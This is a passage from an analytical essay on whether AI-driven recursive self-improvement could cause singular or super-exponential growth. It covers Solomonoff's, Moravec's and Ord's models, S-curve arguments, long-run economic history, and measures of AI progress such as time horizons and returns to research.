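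Jones has doubts about this result. People have been automating research for at least a century, with computers, lasers, DNA sequencers and the internet, and American growth has not sped up. He notes that growth might have slowed without them, but the model is at least incomplete. One likely fault is that the formula lets a plentiful input make up for a scarce one. If research tasks depend closely on each other, the tasks that machines can't do hold back the whole process, and people end up concentrated in those few tasks. Thorstad's bottleneck is the extreme case, in which no amount of progress elsewhere can make up for the slow part.

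### Solomonoff's shrinking years

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled machines that speed up their own development long before economists took up the question. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from the steady fall in the price of computing. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, computing would get cheaper twice as fast, which would make still more artificial scientists affordable.

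The philosopher Toby Ord reduces the idea to a series. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on those computers now do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, the next a quarter, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

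The table compares this with a case in which every doubling takes at least a quarter of a year, perhaps because the factory needs that long to produce a new chip.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Year, with no minimum | Year, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
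| 9 | 512 | 3.99 | 5 |

The two cases are identical for almost four years. Then computer speed reaches infinity in the first, while in the second it settles into four doublings a year, or exponential growth of 16-fold a year. By year ten, computers in the second case would be more than 500 million times as fast as at the start. If the shortest possible round were a whole year, speed would only double annually after year two, and by year ten it would be 512 times the original. Growth is exponential with either minimum, but by year ten the speeds differ by a factor of about a million.

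Solomonoff's own model was more gradual than Ord's series, because it included money and human scientists. He supposed that the cost of computing would halve every four years with only people at work. The date of the infinity depended on how much was spent on AI. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole computer science community at the starting price, the infinity came after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11 years, and with a hundredth it took about 21 and a half, so a 99% cut delayed the infinity by only about 17 years.

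Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, because this had so far required a series of radically new technologies, and nobody could be sure of those not yet discovered. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. He compared the result to all the inventions of the previous century, from relativity to the digital computer, arriving in a single year.

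A similar model in Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, helps show how such a process would look from inside. It assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed, that speed reaches infinity in a finite time. In the case Moravec considered most realistic, people keep working at their steady rate and computers gradually overtake them.

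If computer speed used to double every two years, then almost nine years before the infinity in this mixed case, computers contribute about a twentieth as much research as people and are only 5% faster than the old trend. Two years before the infinity, they contribute as much as people and are twice as fast as the trend. For most of the time the explosion was getting under way, someone tracking only computer speed would have had little reason to expect anything unusual.

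Moravec thought it "surely too optimistic" to suppose that every piece of knowledge multiplies the value of all the others, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. When he instead assumed that computer speed was only proportional to knowledge, growth became exponential. If the number of computers also grew in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rose with the square of knowledge, and the model again produced a singularity.

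All these models need a closed loop, in which better computers speed up the next improvement. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that giving Intel's engineers much slower or much faster computers would have changed the doubling time of Moore's law from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen or seventeen. He thinks human thinking was the slow part, and faster chips did not speed it up. Yudkowsky says he doesn't work at Intel, but his guess fits Naam's observation that the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

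### Super-exponential growth without infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but this is a peculiarity of the equation. Moravec found in 2003 that if the rate of progress is A × (1 + log A), with a natural logarithm, A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Starting from 1, A is 5.6 at time 1, about 600 at time 2 and 194 million at time 3. At time 10 it has more than nine thousand digits. If the rate is A × (1 + log A)² instead, A reaches infinity at time 1.

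Ord gives a general test for whether growth is singular. The rate of progress, f(A), can be any positive function of ability, A. A small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A). If the times for all the gains from the starting level to infinity add up to a finite total, growth is singular. If the total is infinite but progress rises faster than in proportion to ability, growth is super-exponential without a singularity. This happens when the rate is A × log A or A × log A × log(log A), and for an endless series of further functions that each grow very slightly faster than the last.

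A × log A has at least a plausible rationale. If A is the number of AI researchers, each might become slightly more productive as the others' work spreads, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord found that Kurzweil had defended the same form in 2003, using the example of the internet, whose value to each user rises much more slowly than the number of users. But a little duplicated effort, or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas, would push growth out of this class. Ord says that if this were the whole case, the class would be more or less a footnote.

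### Generation time

Ord's main argument is that the equations leave out how long the improvement loop takes. In a differential equation, every tiny gain in ability speeds up progress at once. Real AI systems have to finish designing and training a successor before it can start work. Ord compares this to a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel to the microphone before the loudspeaker can amplify it again, so the volume rises in steps. With 30 metres between them, each step would last about a tenth of a second. For AI, each step, which Ord calls the generation time, might last months or years.

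If the generation time is fixed, no singularity can happen, however large each improvement is. Suppose each generation takes a year and its ability is the square of its predecessor's, so that ability goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. In the fourth year it doubles eight times, or about once every six weeks, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. But only ten generations fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at the end. This is why Ord insists on measuring generation time separately from doubling time.

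He then lets the generation time vary and proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the sum of the generation times is finite and the sum of the improvements is infinite.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the improvements have a finite total, ability can never rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many generations. If the times have a finite total but the improvements don't, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and their combined improvements raise ability above any finite level.

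If each generation adds only one unit of ability but takes half as long as the last, growth is singular. If the generations instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, growth is not singular even when each is a million times as able as its predecessor, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. This process completes more than twelve thousand generations in its first ten years, but ability remains finite at every point in time. Singular growth therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the generations get shorter. The improvements can even get smaller, as long as they don't shrink too quickly.

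Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. A new method of printing chips takes decades to develop, and a better method for a model's initial training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. If there is a shortest possible generation, such as the three-month minimum, singular growth is impossible. Growth can then stay faster than exponential only if the percentage improvement in each generation keeps increasing.

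The theorem shows that r above 1 doesn't automatically mean a singularity, contrary to a common inference in the economic models. An intelligence explosion needn't involve infinity, so the length of the shortest generation may matter more than the exact value of r.

### Ceilings and phases

Ability may also have a ceiling. Jones's equation would need an extra term to include one, because in it ideas get ever harder to find but never run out. With fixed research labour and β above 0, growth keeps slowing but never stops. Jones also considers an economy with a best possible idea. Under full automation, machines would find that idea within a finite time, and the economy would then grow exponentially just by building more machines.

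Ord lists several levels at which machine ability might stop rising. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. A lower ceiling is the most intelligence the available matter and energy can support. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and reaching others takes time. Sandberg points out that even for a civilisation expanding at the speed of light, the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time, so growth that consumes physical resources can't remain exponential forever.

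Other ceilings in Ord's list are closer to present technology. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows, and neural networks and training data have their own limits. Self-improvement might also stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of a weakness in the AI that started it. So two explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels.

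Ord combines a shortest generation time with a ceiling on ability and gets a sequence of four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Generations get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises and growth is super-exponential.
3. Generations can't get any shorter. Ability now grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
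4. Ability nears its ceiling, growth slows, and the curve turns out to be an S-curve.

The series with the three-month minimum goes through the middle two phases. Its doublings speed up until year 3.75 and then come four times a year. If the ceiling were a million times the starting speed, reaching it would take about sixteen more doublings, or roughly four years. The sequence assumes that each generation improves on the last by about the same percentage. Ord finds this quite plausible but doesn't establish it. If each generation instead added the same absolute amount, growth in the third phase would be linear.

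### Why measurements near the start can't settle it

Ord argues that researchers can't predict the future by measuring r for current AI research and consulting the table at the start, unless they already know that r stays constant. Whether growth is singular depends on the returns to ability at every level up to infinity. Returns can improve or worsen as ability rises, and measurements only cover the levels that AI has already passed through.

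Rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure reaches about 310 times its original level after a year. It never becomes infinite, although someone who had read only the economic models might conclude that it would.

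Measurement error makes this worse. The models behave completely differently on either side of the border, but the available measures of AI ability are rough. An estimate of r as 1, give or take 0.1, is consistent with anything from a thousandfold rise by time 10 to an infinite one. Some measures can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening.

Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against. He would also look at whether r is rising or falling, and how far and how quickly generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage when it learns from tasks with checkable answers.

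His warning is stronger for questions about infinity, or about growth through many orders of magnitude, than for the next few doublings. If r has been about 1.3 for several years, each doubling has taken about 81% as long as the one before, and it isn't reckless to expect something similar of the next two or three. A good estimate of r could therefore help predict a limited burst of progress, though it couldn't show where the burst would end.

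### What the equations leave out

The most surprising omission is intelligence. In the version of Jones's model with AI researchers, A stands for the efficiency of software, so the equation describes a growing number of researchers who never become any cleverer. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that modelling an intelligence explosion remains to be done. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought greater gains. That is reasonable, but the result is a lower bound only if the rest of the equation is right. For example, labour is the only input to research in the equation, but AI research also uses up chips for experiments.

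Growth can also speed up a great deal without any improvement loop. Sandberg describes an economic model by Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. Factories can build machines as fast as demand requires, whereas people take many years to grow up. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as now and doubles within months, even though Hanson doesn't assume that faster economic growth speeds up technical progress. Finding that r is below 1 therefore wouldn't show that change would be slow.

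These models produce explosions so easily that one should be cautious about them. Sandberg notes that growth is at least exponential in almost any model where a quantity feeds back into its own increase, and that singularities are common when there are increasing returns, so it is unsurprising that many models of the technological singularity produce one. He thinks the important question is whether a model closely connected to the real world would behave this way.

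Most of the models also leave out human decisions. Sandberg reports Hamacher's complaint that the equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil are too coarse to include competition, coordination problems or resource allocation. In these equations, an AI system starts on its successor as soon as it can. In a company, somebody has to pay for the chips and decide whether to test the new system before letting it design the next one, and a government or a rival may affect that decision. A three-month safety test between generations would have the same effect as the three-month minimum in the table, even if the machines could design each successor in an afternoon.

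## What past growth curves say about runaway growth and S-curves

Whether growth runs away in practice depends on facts that aren't in the equations, so both sides look at past growth. Critics point to rabbit populations, epidemics and the output of oil fields, which looked exponential for a while and then levelled off. Their opponents point to the human population and the world economy, whose percentage growth rates kept rising for thousands of years.

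### Modis's tenfold limit

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, argued against Kurzweil that all natural growth follows S-curves. In a logistic S-curve, the speed of growth is proportional to the growth already achieved multiplied by the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few parents, and slowly at the end because there is little grass left, so their numbers rise fastest in the middle. A rumour, a disease or a new product spreads in the same way, since it needs both people who have it and people who don't.

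Kurzweil accepted that exponentials eventually bend, but he expected this to happen long after the singularity. He also wrote of the "knee" of an exponential, where it seems to shoot upward. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because where it seems to shoot upward depends on the scale of the graph. Modis took the word to mean the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to seriously affect society, and he tried to work out how much growth remains after that.

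A logistic curve starts out close to an exponential and then falls behind it. When the logistic has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, and Modis thought most people would by then agree that the two curves had parted. Growth that still looks exponential must therefore have a ceiling at least seven times as high as its current level. To limit how high the ceiling could be, he argued that a process can't seriously affect society before it has covered about a tenth of its course, just as a rabbit can still eat a seedling less than a tenth of the tree's final height. In his three examples (American oil, transistors on Intel's chips, and world population), the knee fell between 7 and 13% of the ceiling. Growth from the knee to the ceiling would therefore be 7 to 14 times, or roughly tenfold, which is far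 too little for Kurzweil's singularity.

The algebra is right, but it gives only a minimum. The maximum depends entirely on the seedling, and computing is a counterexample. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1995 had 5.5 million transistors, and personal computers had already changed office work by then. The largest processor of 2022 had 114 billion, about 20,000 times as many. So chips had a serious effect on society at less than 0.01% of the transistor count they later reached.

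Modis also made forecasts that one can now check.

| What Modis expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Transistors per processor would rise less than eightfold from about 2012 | They rose about 37-fold by 2022 |
| American economic growth would slow progressively from 2013 | It stayed at about 2 to 3% in most years |
| Internet use outside America and Europe would reach a ceiling at 33% of people | About two-thirds of the whole world was online by 2023 |
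| Windows XP would remain the longest-lived version of Windows | Windows 10 lasted longer, at about six years |

The comparison for transistors is a little unfair, because the 2022 processor is two chips joined together. One chip alone would be about 18 times the 2012 level, still more than double what Modis allowed. AI has also outgrown his limit on at least one measure, METR's time horizon. It was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. If GPT-4 marked the knee, Modis's highest ceiling would have been 56 minutes, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026.

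Modis also had successes. When some people feared that AIDS threatened human survival, he fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. Figures for the following years stayed close to his curve. He thought societies curb trends that threaten them, citing American road deaths, which stayed at around 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades after the mid-1920s even as the number of cars grew. But road deaths were visible every year, and people had decades to respond to them.

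Extrapolating the opposite way did no better. Kurzweil's book had used a graph based on Modis's list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. When Modis fitted an exponential to the amount of change per milestone, the next milestones fell in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Because each gap was about half the last, change would become infinite about two years later, even though it grew only exponentially from one milestone to the next. His logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Change did not become infinite in the early 2020s, so the exponential fit failed. The logistic fit is harder to judge, because what counts as a milestone is subjective. Modis admitted that one of his source lists consisted of his own guesses, and that milestones may seem to crowd together because people remember recent events better.

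### Stacked S-curves

Kurzweil replied in a note published with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He said he had made the same point about S-curves, and that Modis was measuring the wrong things. The number of internet users will level off because there are only so many people, and the number of transistors on a chip tracks only one method of computing. Kurzweil argued that the measure that matters is how many calculations per second a dollar buys after inflation. He said this had grown at least exponentially for over a century, because a new method of computing had taken over whenever the old one reached its limits. He estimated from the physics of computation that a further improvement of "trillions fold" was possible.

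Software had improved too. Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. A count of transistors would not have captured most of this gain, though this is one of the more spectacular cases.

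Modis had anticipated the reply about successive methods, pointing out that a series of S-curves can itself trace out a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Kurzweil was too quick to call this irrelevant, because a run of successful replacements doesn't guarantee another. But the elements are a special case, since nature contains a fixed number of them. Nobody has a comparable count of the possible ways to build a computer or a learning algorithm.

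Modis thought one could find the larger ceiling from the life cycles of the smaller curves. In his model, the cycles lengthen until the halfway point and then shorten, so if a company starts replacing its products three times as often, the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. In Solomonoff's model of self-improving computers, shorter and shorter generations mean growth is about to explode. The same observation therefore supports opposite forecasts, depending on which theory one already believes. The one clear test in Modis's chapter, the Windows series, contradicted his model.

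American oil is a better test of stacking, because it was the example where the S-curve fitted best. On that curve, yearly production should have kept falling after its peak around 1970. It did fall for decades, but then drillers learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and by 2018 the country was producing more than at the old peak. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that mostly attacks the S-curve argument, describes a case where stacking stopped. Each generation of aircraft engine took over from the last until the airspeed record reached about 3,500 km/h, where it has stayed because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Modis similarly predicted that people would stop wanting faster computers long before computers reached Kurzweil's figures, as they had stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators.

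Stacked S-curves can add up to almost any shape. Suppose each new method has ten times the ceiling of the last. If a new one arrives every ten years, ability rises tenfold a decade, which is exponential growth. If each takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, the average growth rate keeps falling. If the first takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many arrive within 20 years, which produces a mathematical singularity. The S-shape of each method doesn't help us choose between these cases. AI research has had "winters", in which progress and funding dried up for years.

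In a short comment on the chapter, Vinge said the critical question was how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far. This seems a better question than whether growth will level off. If superhuman intelligence needs only five times the present level of some technology, growth could reach that level even under Modis's tenfold limit.

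### Why early data rarely reveal the ceiling

Forecasting with an S-curve requires knowing roughly where the ceiling is. In the table, three quantities start at 1 with a growth rate of 1. Two follow logistic curves with different ceilings, and the third has no ceiling.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
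| 4 | 35.5 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 80 | 388 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 2,297 | 2,981 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 6,878 | 22,026 |

One ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other, but at time 2 the quantities differ by only 6%. By time 4 the curve with the lower ceiling has clearly bent, while the other is still within 1% of endless exponential growth, so someone measuring it would not know it had a ceiling.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is only 1% below where it started, for instance 49.5% a year instead of 50%. Few measurements of technology are precise enough to detect that difference.

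In his own chapter, Modis fitted one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and another to population since the time of Christ. Both fit their data well, but the first levels off below 10 billion and the second at 1,750 billion, in about the year 2700. He put the uncertainty of the second ceiling at up to 75% either way, which is far too little to cover the gap.

Jin, Ni and colleagues applied the method to AI in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025). They counted research papers that mention large language models and found that a logistic curve fitted the running total better than an exponential did. They then fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI, to the number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. This sum fitted better than a single logistic curve, which fitted better than an exponential. In the three-curve fit, the present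 wave grows fastest in about 2024. Jin and colleagues concluded that the wave would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there was a fundamental breakthrough, and that a singularity was therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The data ended in 2023, just before the supposed midpoint, so the forecast of the second half of the wave comes from the shape of the formula. "Fade" here means that the fitted curve has covered about 97% of its course, which is how the closing date is set. Counts of papers or systems also don't measure what the systems can do. Researchers could publish fewer papers about language models because they had moved on to something better, or because AI systems had taken over the research inside companies that publish little. The proviso about a breakthrough also leaves room for another S-curve on top of the three already in the fitted model.

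In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to a measure of ability, the METR time horizons of 15 leading models, and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the fit implied that time horizons would never much exceed twice their mid-2025 level. The S-curve had a far smaller average error than METR's exponential, but the comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizons themselves, which gives most of the weight to the few latest and longest ones.

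They also gave a reason to expect a slowdown. In a second model, ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the newer technique of training it to reason step by step. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning training began to produce rapid gains just as gains from the underlying model were running out. Without another breakthrough of similar size, ability would level off. This is a sensible hypothesis about causes, and further evidence could test it.

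The first S-curve failed quickly. Astral Codex Ten gives it first place in a "hall of fame" of S-curves that people saw too early, because the next model scored far above it. By May 2026, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was more than four times its figure for GPT-5, a model released two months after the supposed midpoint. The other entries are United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out, and solar power forecasts that repeatedly showed new installations levelling off. Ge and colleagues had offered their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The failure rules out their ceiling, but growth towards a higher one would have looked the same so far.

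Drawing an S-curve may not make a forecast more accurate, though some people prefer it because the general shape is right. In *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant said that people who use this fact to predict growth tend to be just as wrong as those who don't. The table supports this. If the true ceiling is 10,000, a forecast that assumes a ceiling of 100 is wrong by a factor of more than 20 at time 8, while one that assumes no ceiling is wrong by about 30%. If the true ceiling is 100, the forecast that assumes no ceiling does far worse.

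Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. Under this rule, they should expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. If the present era of AI began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least another s years is then 7/(7 + s), which gives a 22% chance of it ending within two years and an even chance of it lasting seven more. The weakness is that these odds depend on the starting date. If the era instead began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, as the second model of Ge and colleagues suggests, the trend was less than two years old when the essay appeared and had an even chance of ending within another two. The rule also predicts only that a trend will continue, so it doesn't support an intelligence explosion, in which growth would speed up.

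### Population and the world economy

The best historical evidence for runaway growth comes from human history as a whole. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer studied estimates of world population going back a million years. As Ord summarises the result, the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size at the time. Kremer explained this with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and better technology feeds more people.

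If the percentage growth rate is proportional to population, the exponent r in the earlier equation is 2 and growth is singular. Kremer also tested the loop without relying on the shape of the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several parts of the world. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, which together had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The regions are few and differ in many other ways, but the comparison is still better evidence than a curve alone.

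In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population. It reached infinity on the date they gave in their paper's title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Population stopped following the curve within about a decade. The world had roughly one billion people in 1804, two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022, so the last three doublings took 123, 47 and 48 years. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than have children.

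David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a curve to world economic output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks. His central projection reached infinity in 2047. He didn't expect that to happen, but took it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent steady growth suggests. Estimates of ancient output are largely estimates of population multiplied by a guess at income, so Roodman's result is less independent of Kremer's evidence than it looks.

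The slowdown counts heavily against taking Roodman's date literally. World output grew at about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown at about 3% in recent decades, although the economy is now several times as large. If the growth rate rose with output, it should have gone up. If it rises with the square root of output, so that r is 1.5, the time left until infinity is 2 divided by the growth rate, which is 40 years at 5% and 67 years at 3%. This calculation would have put infinity in 2005 if done in 1965, and puts it in the 2090s if done now. For infinity to arrive in 2047, the economy would have needed to grow at about 7% a year in 2019, when it actually grew at below 3%.

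Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the same history into three eras of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with a step up in the growth rate between them. In its fitted model, output doubled about every 224,000 years in the first era, every 900 years in the second and every six years in the third. If another step of similar size followed, output would double within days or weeks. Hanson said the pattern suggested this only weakly, which is right, since three eras give only two transitions. Steps fit the past sixty years better than a smooth curve does, because they don't require growth to speed up within an era. But doubling every six years means growth of about 12% a year, more than twice the rate of the 1960s, so the model fits the industrial era poorly. It also doesn't explain what would cause the next step,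 and gives only a vague date for it.

Whether the slowdown also counts against an intelligence explosion depends on why it happened. In Kremer's loop, better technology led to more people and so to more ideas. Once richer families began having fewer children, better technology no longer produced more researchers, and growth stopped accelerating. AI systems that could do research would restore the loop, because a richer economy could run more of them. The long record is therefore moderate evidence that growth speeds up when technology increases the number of minds improving it, but it is not evidence that AI will be able to replace those minds. Extrapolating past output is also a poor way to predict when AI might do so.

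In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano proposed a test of whether such a change would be gradual, and predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% a year, a doubling takes about 23 years. A four-year doubling needs 19% a year, which the world economy has never come near, so even Christiano's gradual case would be the fastest growth in history. The four-year doubling would still give some warning. If growth followed Kremer's curve, with r equal to 2, it would end two years before the one-year doubling began. If a machine instead took output from ordinary growth to doubling within months, there would be no four-year doubling first.

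The yardstick is clear and doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence. But it measures output, which depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and build things with it. Machine ability could rise enormously inside a few laboratories before world output changed at all.

### How the measure shapes the curve

Economists roughly agree on how to measure output, but there is less agreement on how to measure AI progress, which can look like an S-curve, a straight line or an explosion depending on the measure.

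Many benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which can't rise above 100. If a model starts at 10% and its odds of answering correctly triple every year, its score rises to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and then 96%. The scores form an S-curve even though the odds grow exponentially. A flattening score may therefore mean only that the test has become too easy.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, avoids this problem because it has no maximum. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of those attempting them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that combining so many tests makes the index harder to interpret, since it isn't tied to anything outside the tests. Its starting point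 and unit size are conventions. Subtracting 100 from every score would change the percentage growth rates but nothing about the models. As with chess ratings, equal gains in points multiply the odds of success by equal factors, so a straight line on the ECI doesn't show that progress is merely linear.

METR's time horizon does tie ability to something outside the tests, namely the time software engineers need for the same tasks. The main version gives the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's basic formula, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount whenever the task length doubles, so each equal step in a model's estimated ability multiplies its time horizon by the same factor. An exponential rise in time horizons and a straight line on an index like the ECI can therefore describe the same progress.

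This depends on tasks getting harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that. They found that difficulty hardly rises for task lengths between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but a period of faster growth may come partly from this range of similarly difficult tasks, not necessarily from models improving faster.

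Ord warns that perfect reliability can make a time horizon infinite. Suppose, for example, that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, and that developers reduce that chance by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Hours completed without a fatal mistake | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 17 hours |
| 1 | 97% | 23 hours |
| 2 | 98% | 34 hours |
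| 3 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 4 | 100% | infinite |

The last column grows by 34%, then 51%, then 101%, and then reaches infinity, as in the singular models. The middle column rises by one point a year and stops at 100%. Ord compares this with an early puzzle about black holes. The mathematical description published in 1916 contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates and that nothing physical became infinite there. A measure based on the time between failures can mislead in the same way.

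A model with an infinite time horizon would be extremely useful, since people could leave it to work on certain tasks for as long as they liked. But perfect reliability on those tasks wouldn't necessarily make it faster at designing its successor. As Ord notes, a time horizon is a duration rather than a speed, so an infinite one is unlikely to bring the rapidly shrinking generation times that singular growth requires.

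## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Time horizons and benchmark scores show what AI systems can do, but not how much research it took to get them there. Economists measure that with a ratio:

Return to research = growth rate of the technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

If research effort grows by 10% a year and the technology improves by 15%, the return is 1.5. Estimates for AI usually measure improvement in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. This partly avoids the problem of scale that affects chess ratings, because half as much computation is half as much in any unit.

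### From growth rates to a return

The ratio comes from Jones's equation, where λ measures how much extra researchers add and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by the level of technology, A, gives its growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate of technology rises with the number of researchers (L) and falls as new ideas get harder to find. When growth is steady, the two effects cancel, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The return is therefore λ ÷ β. Researchers often call this number r too, but it isn't the exponent r from the earlier equation. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the return is 1.5. Both pass 1 at the same point, when λ equals β.

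So when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a return of 1 is also the border between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down. Nobody has yet observed a workforce of AI researchers double several times, but companies have doubled their human research staff, so economists use the effect of hiring to predict the effect of automation. This assumes that an extra AI researcher would add as much as an extra person did.

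### Chips and the whole economy

The best-known estimates of this kind are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, including Jones. For the American economy, technology here means total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't account for. It grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives a return of 0.27, and Bloom's own method gives about 0.32.

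The return was much higher for chips than for the economy as a whole. The effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, and produced about 21 doublings in the number of transistors, so the return was about 5. Ideas got harder to find in both chips and the wider economy, but the increase in difficulty was fast enough to slow down fully automated research only in the wider economy.

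These figures depend on how one measures research effort. Bloom and colleagues measured it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with four or more years of college, although a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. They gave up on studying the falling price of light because the fall came from generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't tell whose research to count. Critics have argued that the results change under other reasonable measures of effort, especially for Moore's law.

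Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the American data in *Estimating Idea Production*. They found that research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly for decades, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. They estimated a similar return, about 0.25, but couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the measured effort had no effect on productivity.

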